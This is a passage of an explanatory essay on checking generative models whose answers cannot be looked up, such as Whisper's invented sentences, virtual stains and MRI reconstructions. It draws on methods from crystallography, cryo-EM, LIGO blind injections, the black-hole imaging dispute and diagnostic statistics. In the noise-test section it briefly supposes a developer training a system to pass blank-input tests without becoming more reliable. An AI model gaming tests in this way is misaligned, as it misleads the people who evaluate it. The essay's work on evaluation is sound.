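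A study can do better by having readers look for something specific and checking their findings against another measurement. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images*, did this with microbleeds, tiny deposits left by bleeding in the brain. Blinded readers examined images of 69 patients reconstructed in two ways, with a different MR sequence as the reference, and the sharper reconstruction improved detection. This design lets researchers count both the microbleeds that readers miss and those they report but the reference doesn't confirm. The reference sequence can also be wrong, and medicine has developed statistics for that problem.

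AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* reports on a study led by Sebastian Altmann in Mainz, which found that readers detected recent stroke damage better on accelerated scans than on conventional ones. Artefacts in most sequences therefore don't necessarily mean that patients are worse off overall. But finding more lesions helps only if the extra ones are real, and software that added false spots would also raise the count.

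### Pathologists and virtual stains

Virtual staining is meant to avoid staining the tissue chemically, so the second source is missing by design. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested what pathologists can judge without that source in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, an earlier version of the paper on the AQuA detector. Three board-certified pathologists, working independently and blinded, scored virtual stains without the chemical ones. They gave separate marks from 1 to 4 for the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the space between cells, and an average above 2 counted as acceptable.

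The results cover 127 kidney images and 99 lung images on which the pathologists reached a consensus. Fully trained staining networks produced 66 of the kidney images and 59 of the lung images. The pathologists accepted all but one image in each of these two groups, and the lung image they rejected consisted almost entirely of red blood cells. The 98.5 per cent agreement between AQuA and the pathologists comes from the kidney group, where AQuA accepted all 66 images and the pathologists accepted 65.

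The other 61 kidney and 40 lung images came from poorly trained networks. The pathologists rejected those with obvious faults but accepted some with realistic but invented features. Huang and colleagues show examples in which the virtual stain doesn't match the chemical stain of the same tissue. A study without chemical stains would have recorded these images as successes.

Quality scores therefore didn't reliably track faithfulness. The pathologists weren't necessarily at fault, since they had been asked about the quality of the stain and had no way to check its content. It is harder to say how often they would miss invented content in practice, because the study left out images they disagreed on, and Oh and colleagues' objection to its unfinished networks applies here too.

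The pathologists in this test did not make a diagnosis either. *Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* (De Haan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did test diagnosis. The researchers used kidney biopsies from 58 people, which had the standard stain, and generated virtual versions of the additional stains that specialists use to tell kidney diseases apart. Three kidney pathologists made diagnoses with and without the virtual stains, and a fourth judged the results. The virtual stains improved the diagnoses (p = 0.0095), and a separate study found their quality statistically equivalent to that of chemical stains.

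This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a quality score, because it concerns the decision a doctor has to make. The pathologists also had the real standard stain throughout, so they could compare a doubtful virtual image with it. But De Haan and colleagues measured quality and diagnosis in separate studies, so we can't tell from their results whether the images pathologists rated highest also led to the most accurate diagnoses. An image with realistic but invented details could easily be rated highly and still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

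### Sentences that nobody spoke

Anyone who has kept a recording can check a speech recognition transcript against it. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, examined transcripts of 13,140 short recordings by OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people without it. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no counterpart in the audio.

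Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of the inventions as harmful, for instance because they added violence or made up facts about the people being discussed. In a conventional error rate, which is based on the number of wrong words, such a sentence would count only as a few extra words. Inventions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7 per cent of recordings, against 1.2 per cent for the others), and the researchers linked them to longer stretches without speech. People with aphasia tend to pause more, so a weakness in the software that seems neutral affects them more than others.

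Inventions in 1 per cent of segments can still affect many conversations. If each segment independently had that chance of containing an invention, about 45 per cent of conversations with 60 segments would contain at least one.

Blinding matters less here than in a study of image quality, because most disputes about what somebody said can be settled by checking the recording. The researchers ran Whisper twice on the same audio and checked by hand only the transcripts that differed. Like semantic entropy, this method misses invented text that is the same in every run, so the true rate may have been higher.

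Later work suggests that repeated inventions do occur. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper recordings of various non-speech sounds. The correct transcript of such a recording is blank, so any word in the output is invented, and nobody has to prepare a reference transcript. They found that certain phrases recurred and that removing these phrases from transcripts afterwards reduced errors.

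*Calm-Whisper* (2025) examined 20 attention heads, which are small components of the network, and traced over 75 per cent of the inventions on one collection of city noises to three of them. Retraining those three reduced inventions on recordings without speech by more than 80 per cent and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary speech. These measurements were made on noise, so they don't update the 1 per cent figure for conversation. They do show that developers can test for and partly repair a failure that users noticed.

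A transcript can't be checked against the recording once the audio is deleted. In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool is based on Whisper, erased the original recordings for data safety reasons. A doctor who reads the notes soon after the appointment may still remember what the patient said, but months later nobody can tell an invented symptom from a real one if it fits the rest of the record.

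### Images with nothing to compare

A test with entirely synthetic images shows most clearly how well experts judge by appearance alone. *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. At first the radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study. After they rated the technical quality of images made with ChatGPT, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and only 41 per cent had identified AI-generated images.

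Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they told real and synthetic images apart with an average accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58 to 92 per cent and did not correlate with years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better. Scores on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a model built to generate them, ranged from 62 to 78 per cent.

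The study measures only whether experts can recognise a synthetic image, because the images were not translations or reconstructions of a patient's data. An invented vessel in an otherwise genuine scan may be harder to notice, because everything around it is real. In the second part, the radiologists also knew that synthetic images were common. In ordinary work, inventions that matter may be rare, and most suspicions could then be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays were synthetic and a radiologist judged 75 per cent of each kind correctly, the radiologist would flag 75 synthetic images and 2,475 real ones. Following up every suspicion would mean 2,550 repeat X-rays, and 25 synthetic images would still go unnoticed.

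## How the physical sciences validate results they cannot look up

A crystallographer who works out the structure of a new protein has no correct structure to compare it with, and the astronomers who made the first image of a black hole had no earlier image to check it against. Their methods, like generative models, combine incomplete data with assumptions and can produce convincing structures that don't exist. Physical scientists have developed several ways to catch such errors without knowing the answer, and people who test generative models have begun to use some of them.

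### Measurements left out of the fit

In X-ray crystallography, researchers send X-rays through a crystal and record how strongly it scatters them in many directions. Each measurement is a reflection, and its strength gives an amplitude, $F_{obs}$. The researchers propose positions for the atoms, calculate the amplitudes $F_{calc}$ that those atoms would produce, and adjust the positions to improve the match. The R factor is the total disagreement as a share of the total measured amplitude, with a constant k that puts both on the same scale:

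$$R = \frac{\sum \big|F_{obs} - k\,F_{calc}\big|}{\sum F_{obs}}$$

This check tests consistency with the data, and a wrong structure can pass it. According to the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), researchers can lower R almost at will by adding adjustable parameters to the model or using fewer observations. Brünger (1992), in *Free R value*, cited several then-recent cases in which incorrect models had reached fairly good R values.

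Brünger's remedy was to set some reflections aside before refinement and never use them to adjust the model. The free R factor is the R factor calculated only from those reflections. In one set of refinements that the IUCr describes, researchers set aside a random 10 per cent of the data.

Suppose researchers compare how well two models explain six reflections, two of which they have held out. The flexible model has more adjustable parameters than the simple one, and k is 1.

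| Reflection | Measured amplitude | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the fit | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Used in the fit | 80 | 86 | 81 |
| Used in the fit | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| Used in the fit | 40 | 35 | 39 |
| Held out | 60 | 54 | 35 |
| Held out | 40 | 46 | 65 |

On the four reflections used in the fit, the simple model is off by a total of 20 out of 200, so R is 10 per cent. The flexible model is off by 2, so R is 1 per cent. On the two held-out reflections, the simple model is off by 12 out of 100 and the flexible one by 50, so their free R factors are 12 and 50 per cent. The flexible model used its extra parameters to fit the measurement errors in the first four reflections, which didn't help to predict the other two because their errors are different.

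The free R factor works only if the held-out reflections are new to the model. If a crystal contains several copies of a molecule in a symmetrical arrangement, some held-out reflections may be nearly identical to ones used in refinement. A team that refines fifty versions and keeps the one with the lowest free R has also indirectly fitted the held-out data. More broadly, *Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures* (2015) confirms that both R factors depend on how researchers compute them, and that either can be manipulated to make a model look better.

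Held-out data also can't expose errors in what the instrument never records. In the earlier example of two pixels with a mean of 5, a user could record the mean twice and hold out the second reading, but both (9, 1) and (1, 9) would predict it perfectly.

To apply this method to a generative model, the user has to know the measurement process A and have data to spare. A hospital could give a reconstruction network 90 per cent of the frequencies that an MR scanner recorded, apply A to the output to predict the other 10 per cent, and compare the prediction with the recorded values. If the network had invented a vessel that affected those frequencies, the prediction would be wrong. Withholding data makes the image worse, since an accelerated scan has little data to begin with. Hakim and colleagues' study used a similar check, comparing an accelerated scan with other sequences from the same examination.

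### Einstein from noise

In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. The beam must be weak to avoid destroying the molecules, so the pictures are mostly noise, and the copies lie at unknown angles. Software turns and shifts each picture to match a template, then averages the pictures. Averaging cancels random noise as long as the noise did not affect the alignment.

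Richard Henderson, a pioneer of the method, drew attention in 2013 to what happens when the pictures contain no molecule at all. If the template is a portrait of Albert Einstein, the average of the aligned noise is a recognisable portrait of Einstein. The procedure, as *Einstein from Noise* (2024) sets it out, has three steps:

1. Compare each noise picture with the portrait at every possible shift, and find the shift at which the two correlate best.
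2. Move the picture by that amount.
3. Average all the moved pictures.

Every noise picture has some position at which its bright specks fall on the bright parts of the portrait, and the alignment step finds that position. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, each containing random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the template is bright on the left and dark on the right. The only possible shift swaps the two pixels, so alignment always puts the brighter one on the left. The brighter pixel averages 0.56 and the darker one −0.56, so the average of the aligned pictures is a faint copy of the template. Without alignment, both pixels average 0.

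More data make the false pattern look more certain without making it smaller. With 100 pictures, the left pixel has a standard error of about 0.08. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.008, so the same pattern looks ten times more certain. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified version of the problem in cryo-electron microscopy. It also shows that the bias remains when the data contain a weak signal. Under one condition on the template, a signal of amplitude η changes the average by at most an amount proportional to η², so making a faint signal ten times weaker could reduce its effect a hundredfold.

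The average also resembles the template more closely as the number of noise pictures, n, grows. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) cites earlier results showing that the mean squared difference between the two images' Fourier phases, which largely determine where shapes and edges appear, falls in proportion to 1/n. The paper extends the analysis to methods that repeat the alignment many times, and notes that Einstein from noise played a prominent part in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule.

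### Comparing two halves of the data

To avoid mistaking noise for structure, researchers usually divide the pictures at random into two halves and refine each half separately. They then compare the two maps of the molecule, from coarse features to fine ones. Once the maps stop agreeing, any finer detail is probably noise, because each half contains different noise.

This comparison fails if both halves start from the same template. In the two-pixel example, each half would give about (0.56, −0.56), and the halves would agree almost perfectly although neither contains a signal. Researchers can reduce the problem by blurring the template heavily first. Any agreement on fine detail then can't come from the template, though agreement on the overall shape still can.

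Chen, McMullan and colleagues, including Henderson, describe another test in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (2013). They replace the fine detail in the pictures with noise and process them again. Any fine detail in the new map must come from the processing, so its strength measures how much the original map may have been overfitted. They also observe that other researchers had been reluctant to use the two main methods of avoiding overfitting, because both give lower estimates of resolution. Stricter checks would presumably make the results of companies that sell generative models look worse too.

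The simplest noise test for a generative model uses an input whose correct output is empty, such as the recordings without speech that Barański and colleagues gave Whisper. A hospital could test MR reconstruction on data recorded with nobody in the scanner, and any anatomy in the image would come from the network's training. However, the test works only if the system accepts such inputs and processes them normally. A developer could also train the system to return a blank image for pure noise without making it more reliable on faint signals. Replacing only part of the input with noise, as Chen and colleagues did, would be harder to evade. For example, a tester could cover one sentence of a recording with noise and check whether a plausible sentence still appears in its place in the transcript.

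The half-dataset test is harder to adapt because a trained network applies the same learned template to both halves. If a hospital splits the recorded MR frequencies in half and reconstructs an image from each half with the same network, a network that tends to draw a vessel in a particular place may draw it in both images. Using two networks trained on scans of different patients would be a better test. The networks in the ensembles that Oh and colleagues used for virtual staining had different random starting weights but the same training images, so a bias in those images could have affected every network.

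### The blind injection of 2010

The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein's theory. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly, so the researchers had no real example to test their search on. They agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals to the data. These colleagues could add one signal, several or none, and kept the details in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete.

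On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. The search compares the data with a large set of predicted signals, so it risks the same error as the Einstein portrait, since noise will sometimes match a template by chance. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, explain how the team measured that risk:

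1. They shifted the recording from one detector in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites. No real wave could then appear in both recordings at once, so every match had to be an accident.
2. They repeated this with every possible multiple of five seconds over four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of about 200,000 years of accidental matches.
3. They found five accidents at least as strong as the September event, or one in 40,000 years.
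4. They had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, which gave noise six chances to produce such an event. Dividing 40,000 by six gives a false alarm about once in 7,000 years.

All five accidental matches paired the September signal in one detector with unrelated noise in the other. When the team left out eight seconds of data around the event, no accidental match was as strong as the event. The rate of one in 7,000 years was a cautious estimate, because the candidate's own signal had raised the background the researchers compared it with.

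The researchers checked seismometers, magnetometers and other instruments for an ordinary cause and found none. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that their colleagues had planted the signal.

The test showed that the search could find such a signal, but the analysts' description of the source differed from the one in the envelope. They had concluded that the signal came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. According to the envelope, it came from a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. LIGO attributes both differences to the software that created the false signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error in the signal for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered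 the right values. Simply marking their answers against the envelope would have wrongly blamed the analysts, so someone also needs to check the planted content in a test like this.

According to slides from LIGO (2017), secrecy also gave every scientist a reason to doubt the event, whatever they had hoped or believed beforehand, because the signal might have been planted. A real discovery would therefore require confirmation that nobody had planted it. Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, recalls that when colleagues learned at a meeting that the injection team had not planted a signal, one of them slowly asked for this to be repeated.

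A single success is weak evidence of how often the search works, because a search that found only one signal in twenty would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test. LIGO and Virgo had run blind tests before, including one that *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes in an appendix, but there were too few to measure a detection rate. Abadie and colleagues measured it by adding many simulated signals to the data by computer and counting how many the search found at each distance. Those tests were not blind, so they measured the software's sensitivity but not the judgement of the people who used it.

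A hospital could run a similar exercise on the people who review its generated images. It would tell the reviewers that some images contained planted errors, but not which ones, and count how many they caught. HalluGen could supply the errors. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove those images before anyone used them to treat a patient. Like the planted tests of detectors and language-model judges described earlier, this exercise evaluates the checker. Testing the generator itself requires planting something in the input.

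### Spike and recovery

Chemists do this routinely with samples of blood, soil or food. Other substances in a sample can interfere with an instrument, and the chemist doesn't know the true concentration. So they measure the sample, add a known amount of the substance of interest (the spike), and measure again. Suppose that a sample reads 10 units, the chemist adds 5, and it then reads 14. The reading rose by 4 when it should have risen by 5:

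$$\text{recovery} = \frac{14 - 10}{5} = 80\%$$

If the instrument misses the same share of the substance that was there originally, the true concentration was 10/0.8, or 12.5 units. This is consistent with the second reading, since 80 per cent of 17.5 is 14.

The calculation assumes that the error is proportional. Suppose instead that the sample contains 7 units and some other substance always adds 3 to the reading. The sample reads 10, and after the chemist adds 5 units it reads 15. Recovery is 100 per cent, but the original reading is still 3 too high, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels a constant error. Recovery can also be misleading if the added substance behaves differently from the original. A pesticide bound to soil for years may be harder to extract than a fresh dose.

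For a generative model, the spike is a known detail that the tester adds to the input, and recovery is the share of cases in which it appears in the output. As in chemistry, the tester also runs the unaltered inputs and subtracts any detections. Suppose a tester adds a small tumour to each of 100 healthy scans, and the translated images show a tumour at that location in 85 cases. If the network also produces a tumour there for 20 of the original scans, recovery is (85 − 20)/100, or 65 per cent. But if it adds a false blood vessel to every output, with or without the spike, recovery doesn't change. The method measures how well a system preserves a particular kind of content, and it can miss other false details.

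Iagaru and colleagues pasted anatomical details into MR scans, and the U-Net recovered almost nothing of them because the researchers had chosen details that hardly affect the recorded data. To measure the network rather than the scanner, a tester has to choose spikes (known details added as a test) that the scanner records. In either case, the spike has to be added before measurement, since a tumour drawn onto finished data may have sharp edges that no scanner would produce. The verbalizers that recovered secret words from fine-tuned language models passed a similar test, in which training the model served as the spike.

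### Four teams and a ring

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio telescopes around the world. In April 2017 it observed the centre of the galaxy M87, where astronomers expected to find a black hole surrounded by a bright ring. Each pair of telescopes measures one spatial frequency of the image at a time, much as an MR scanner does. Because the network has few telescopes, most frequencies are missing, so many different images fit the data.

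*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration tried to avoid finding a ring just because it expected one. The collaboration first divided its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their results or the quality of the data with one another. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and is also smooth, compact or simple in some other way. All four teams produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across with a brighter southern side. Their images differed considerably in the ring's thickness and in how its brightness varied.

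Agreement between teams protects well against one person's bias, but all four teams had the same data with the same gaps. In the second stage, the researchers addressed this by simulating what the telescopes would have recorded from artificial sources shaped like a ring, a crescent, a solid disc and a pair of separate blobs. They then ran three imaging programs with thousands of combinations of settings. They kept a combination only if its images of M87 fitted the real data on all four days and its images of the artificial sources were, on average, accurate to within the telescope's resolution.

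| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP (CLEAN) | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 |

They also checked whether their choice of sources had determined the outcome. For instance, they chose the settings for imaging the disc using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, and all three programs still produced a disc. If the gaps in the data turned every compact source into a ring, the disc should have appeared as a ring too.

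### The dispute over the ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) obtained a different image from the collaboration's published data in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*. Their image shows a bright core with a knot beside it and a jet extending outwards, as earlier lower-frequency observations would suggest. They argue that the ring is an artefact with two causes.

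The first is the pattern of gaps in the data. The telescopes recorded no frequencies with a spacing of 44 to 46 microarcseconds, close to the diameter of the ring, so before any correction even a single point of light produces false copies of itself about 45 microarcseconds away, with more than 70 per cent of its brightness. The second is the field of view. The collaboration's DIFMAP script searches for light only within a small circle. When Miyoshi and colleagues removed this limit, a core and knot replaced the ring. The collaboration warns in its paper that a wrongly restricted field of view can create false structure.

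One might expect the data to settle the matter. Each telescope adds an unknown error to the phases it records, so astronomers add up the phases around a triangle of telescopes. If ψ is a true phase and e is a telescope's error, the errors cancel:

$$(\psi_{12} + e_1 - e_2) + (\psi_{23} + e_2 - e_3) + (\psi_{31} + e_3 - e_1) = \psi_{12} + \psi_{23} + \psi_{31}$$

Miyoshi and colleagues compared this sum, the closure phase, with the value calculated from each image. For the first two days, the typical difference was 40.5 degrees for their image and 38.5 for the ring. For the last two, it was 43.2 and 43.7. By this measure, neither image fits better. They add that many other images would have similarly small differences, and that both images must differ from the truth, because the difference doesn't shrink as it should when they average over longer periods.

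Their most striking experiment used simulated data from a single point of light. They calibrated the data as if the source were a ring, searched for light within a narrow circle, and got a ring, even when the data contained no noise. They also got two points when they assumed the source was two points. This resembles Einstein from noise, with calibration in place of alignment.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data* replies that the reanalysis rests on a flawed understanding of the collaboration's data and methods. It says that rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view, and that the data contain little information about a large jet. It also lists four independent analyses that recovered the ring. The same critics later disputed the image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The collaboration's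 *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A* objects that one test begins by calibrating the data to a ring, which the collaboration doesn't do, so the bias it reveals is in the critics' method.

That objection seems fair, and it applies equally to the experiment with a point of light. But it doesn't explain why the critics found that the ring disappeared from the DIFMAP images when they widened the search. The other two programs, however, searched a square 128 microarcseconds wide, about three times the diameter of the ring, and found it too. The best evidence for the ring came in 2024, when the collaboration reported that new observations of M87, with a different pattern of gaps, had confirmed it. An artefact of the old gaps should have changed or disappeared. A separate telescope network has also recorded a ring-like feature at a lower frequency, although *Imaging a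 ring-like structure and the extended jet of M87* (2024) does not rule out that sparse data created some of its finer structure. The critics' image had less support at first, because their case depended on a better fit to the data. Their follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), acknowledges that no other observation had shown the features they found.

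Sagittarius A* was a harder case because it changes within minutes. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that some of the five independent teams obtained ringless images that also fitted the data reasonably well. In the final collection, 2 per cent of the images had no ring. That share depends on which methods and settings the researchers tried, so it doesn't mean that the ring has a 98 per cent chance of being real. Publishing the exceptions is still more informative than publishing a single picture.

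### Independent generators and unfamiliar shapes

To validate a generative model in this way, a hospital would need several systems that are unlikely to make the same mistake, and their independence matters more than their number. Suppose each of four systems has a 10 per cent chance of drawing a false vessel in a particular place. If their errors are independent, all four will make this error together once in 10,000 scans. But if they were trained on the same scans, and this raises the chance of all four making it to 5 per cent, the shared error will occur at least 500 times as often.

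In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, the organisers could have checked the eight reconstructions against each other, even without the complete scans, by looking for a vessel that appeared in only one. This would probably have caught errors peculiar to one system, but it might have missed errors that came from the training data, because all the groups could train on the same public collection.

The test with the withheld disc is easier to apply to generative models. A developer leaves one kind of content out of training, then checks whether the model can still reproduce it. In the experiments described earlier, Iagaru and colleagues' network passed this test with unfamiliar digits when the data contained no noise, but Cohen and colleagues' network failed it with tumours. Generative models need this test more than CLEAN does because they can fill gaps in the data with shapes learned in training,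 while CLEAN builds images from points of light and has no such shapes to use.

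## How translation, medicine and software testing work without a known answer

In the 1850s, a few scholars claimed to be able to read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia. Nobody could confirm their translations, because the language had died out centuries earlier. According to the historian Elena Torres Torres, academics were generally sceptical of Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson's method. One objection was that the same sign could stand for different syllables in different places, which seemed to let a translator find almost anything in a text.

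In March 1857, William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society a sealed translation of an inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I, made from an early copy of a text the British Museum was about to publish. If he had waited for Henry Rawlinson to publish a translation and then agreed with it, sceptics would have attributed the agreement to Rawlinson's authority. The Society asked Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Jules Oppert to translate the same text without contacting one another, and a committee opened the packets in May. The Society published the translations side by side in *Comparative Translations* (1861).

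Talbot and Rawlinson had attempted the whole text, while Hincks had finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs and Oppert 21. The committee found the same general sense in nearly every paragraph. Three of the four had translated a list of 39 countries, and only two or three names differed noticeably. In a hunting scene, Rawlinson wrote that the king killed wild buffaloes, Hincks wrote that he killed elephants, and Talbot left the word untranslated. The translators had often marked the passages where they differed most as doubtful, which suggests they knew where they were guessing.

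Agreement throughout an inscription is very unlikely to be an accident. But as with the four teams that imaged M87, it is strong evidence only if the translators did not share a source of error. The Society's president, Horace Wilson, pointed out that the translators agreed on the names partly because they had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. If one of those values was wrong, everyone who used it would misspell the same country names in the same way. The agreement on whole sentences is better evidence, since wrong sign values would probably have produced nonsense instead of several similar accounts of wars and temples.

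### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have used the same argument to test programs whose correct output is hard to work out. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a tester runs every version on many inputs and accepts the output when all the versions agree. In N-version programming, the finished product also runs the versions side by side and selects the result by vote.

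Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

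Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One program failed 323 times, and each time a program from the other university failed on the same input. If those two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would have been expected to fail together less than once.

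The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Nobody had copied anyone else, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the mistakes.

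The experiment involved students and one fairly small program, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that some supporters of the method had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, because joint failures would be so rare that observing them would take too long.

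The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce programs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Ten programs written by the same model are probably less independent than 27 written by different students, since a misconception in the model's training data could affect all ten.

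### Estimating accuracy when no test is perfect

Doctors often have two tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. When the tests disagree, doctors can't tell which is wrong. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can still estimate the accuracy of both tests from their pattern of agreement, provided that two groups of people with different rates of disease take them.

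Suppose that two clinics each give tests A and B to 1,000 people.

| Result | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 81 | 365 |
| Only A positive | 99 | 135 |
| Only B positive | 89 | 85 |
| Both negative | 731 | 415 |

There are six unknowns. Two are the shares of people who are ill at the clinics, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each test also has a sensitivity, s, which is the share of ill people it detects, and a specificity, c, which is the share of healthy people it clears. Each clinic supplies three equations, because the fourth count follows from the total. For clinic j they are

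$$P_j(A^+ B^+) = \pi_j\, s_A s_B + (1-\pi_j)(1-c_A)(1-c_B)$$

$$P_j(A^+) = \pi_j\, s_A + (1-\pi_j)(1-c_A)$$

$$P_j(B^+) = \pi_j\, s_B + (1-\pi_j)(1-c_B)$$

In the solution, 10 per cent of people at the first clinic and 50 per cent at the second are ill. Test A detects 90 per cent of ill people, test B detects 80 per cent, and each clears 90 per cent of healthy people. Of the 100 ill people at the first clinic, both tests detect 72 (0.9 × 0.8 × 100). Of the 900 healthy people there, both wrongly flag 9 (0.1 × 0.1 × 900). The total is 81, which matches the first count.

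The equations have a second solution, which swaps the ill and the healthy and fits the counts equally well. Similarly, a CycleGAN that exchanges healthy scans and tumour scans can satisfy its losses. Ruling out the second solution requires assuming that the tests are better than guessing.

The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate at both clinics, and that the tests err independently among people with the same true condition. The second assumption can be false, as it was for the 27 programs. Suppose that each test detects 80 of every 100 ill people and never flags a healthy one, but the two tend to miss the same mild cases, so that both detect 76 of the 100 and each detects 4 that the other misses. If their errors were independent, both would detect only 64.

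Someone using Hui and Walter's equations would conclude that A detects 95 per cent of cases, because 76 of the 80 people positive on B are also positive on A. They would get the same figure for B, and would estimate that a clinic with 100 ill people had 84. These wrong answers satisfy all six equations exactly, and would also fit the counts from a third clinic, whatever share of its patients were ill. Researchers can add terms for the correlation, but two tests then provide too little information to determine all the unknowns, so they need some confirmed cases or an assumption from elsewhere.

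A hospital could use the same equations to estimate the accuracy of two detectors of invented content, by running both on images from an old generator and a new one. Both assumptions would be doubtful, because Oh and colleagues' work on virtual staining suggests that detection can become harder as generators improve, and two detectors trained on similar examples may miss the same inventions. If they do, the hospital will overestimate the accuracy of its detectors and underestimate how much its generators invent.

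### Translating questionnaires back

Survey researchers need a question to mean the same in every language, or they will mistake differences in wording for differences between countries. In back-translation, one bilingual person translates the questionnaire and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back so that the result can be compared with the original. Using a second person avoids one weakness of the round-trip machine translation scores described earlier, which is that a single system could undo its own mistakes.

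Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the method with 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, who translated six essays into or back from ten languages. He found it workable, but gave three reasons why a bad translation can still come back well:

- The two translators may share a convention for a word that has no exact equivalent.
- A skilled second translator may make sense of a badly written text and repair it.
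- The first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to turn back into English but hard for people who speak only the other language.

An ambiguous sentence can cause a similar problem. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean Ravi's or Mohan's. If the other language has separate words for the two meanings, the translator has to pick one. Either word can be translated back into English as "his", so the result can match the original exactly even if the translator picked the wrong man.

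Many survey organisations, including the European Social Survey, now prefer a team approach. Two or more translators work separately, then go through their versions question by question with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles any disagreements, and the team tests the questionnaire on people like those who will answer it. Because the team judges the translation itself, it can notice stilted grammar. A forceful member can still persuade the others to accept bad wording, and the method requires several people who know both languages well. Back-translation remains attractive partly because a researcher who speaks only English can read the result.

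*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask AI systems whether they are human, checked its translations using both back-translation and readers. The translation software turned the survey materials back into English in a separate request, without access to the original. Participants also rated how well they had understood the text and how awkward it sounded. Understanding was high in all five languages, but 18.9 per cent of the Chinese ratings and 13.3 per cent of the Hindi ones indicated marked awkwardness, compared with 6.7 to 9.0 per cent in English, French and Spanish. The English text was not translated, so its figure shows how many people find the questions themselves awkward. Back-translation could easily have hidden the difference between languages, because software can turn awkward Hindi into smooth English.

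### Whether people achieve their purpose

Speech translation can be judged by whether the message gets through, which matters more than elegance when someone needs the right medicine at a pharmacy. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested it this way. In the study, 174 English speakers recorded requests of 40 to 60 words, for example to describe symptoms or book a taxi. One of four systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then read the translation and answered up to ten questions about the request, and a bilingual person marked the answers.

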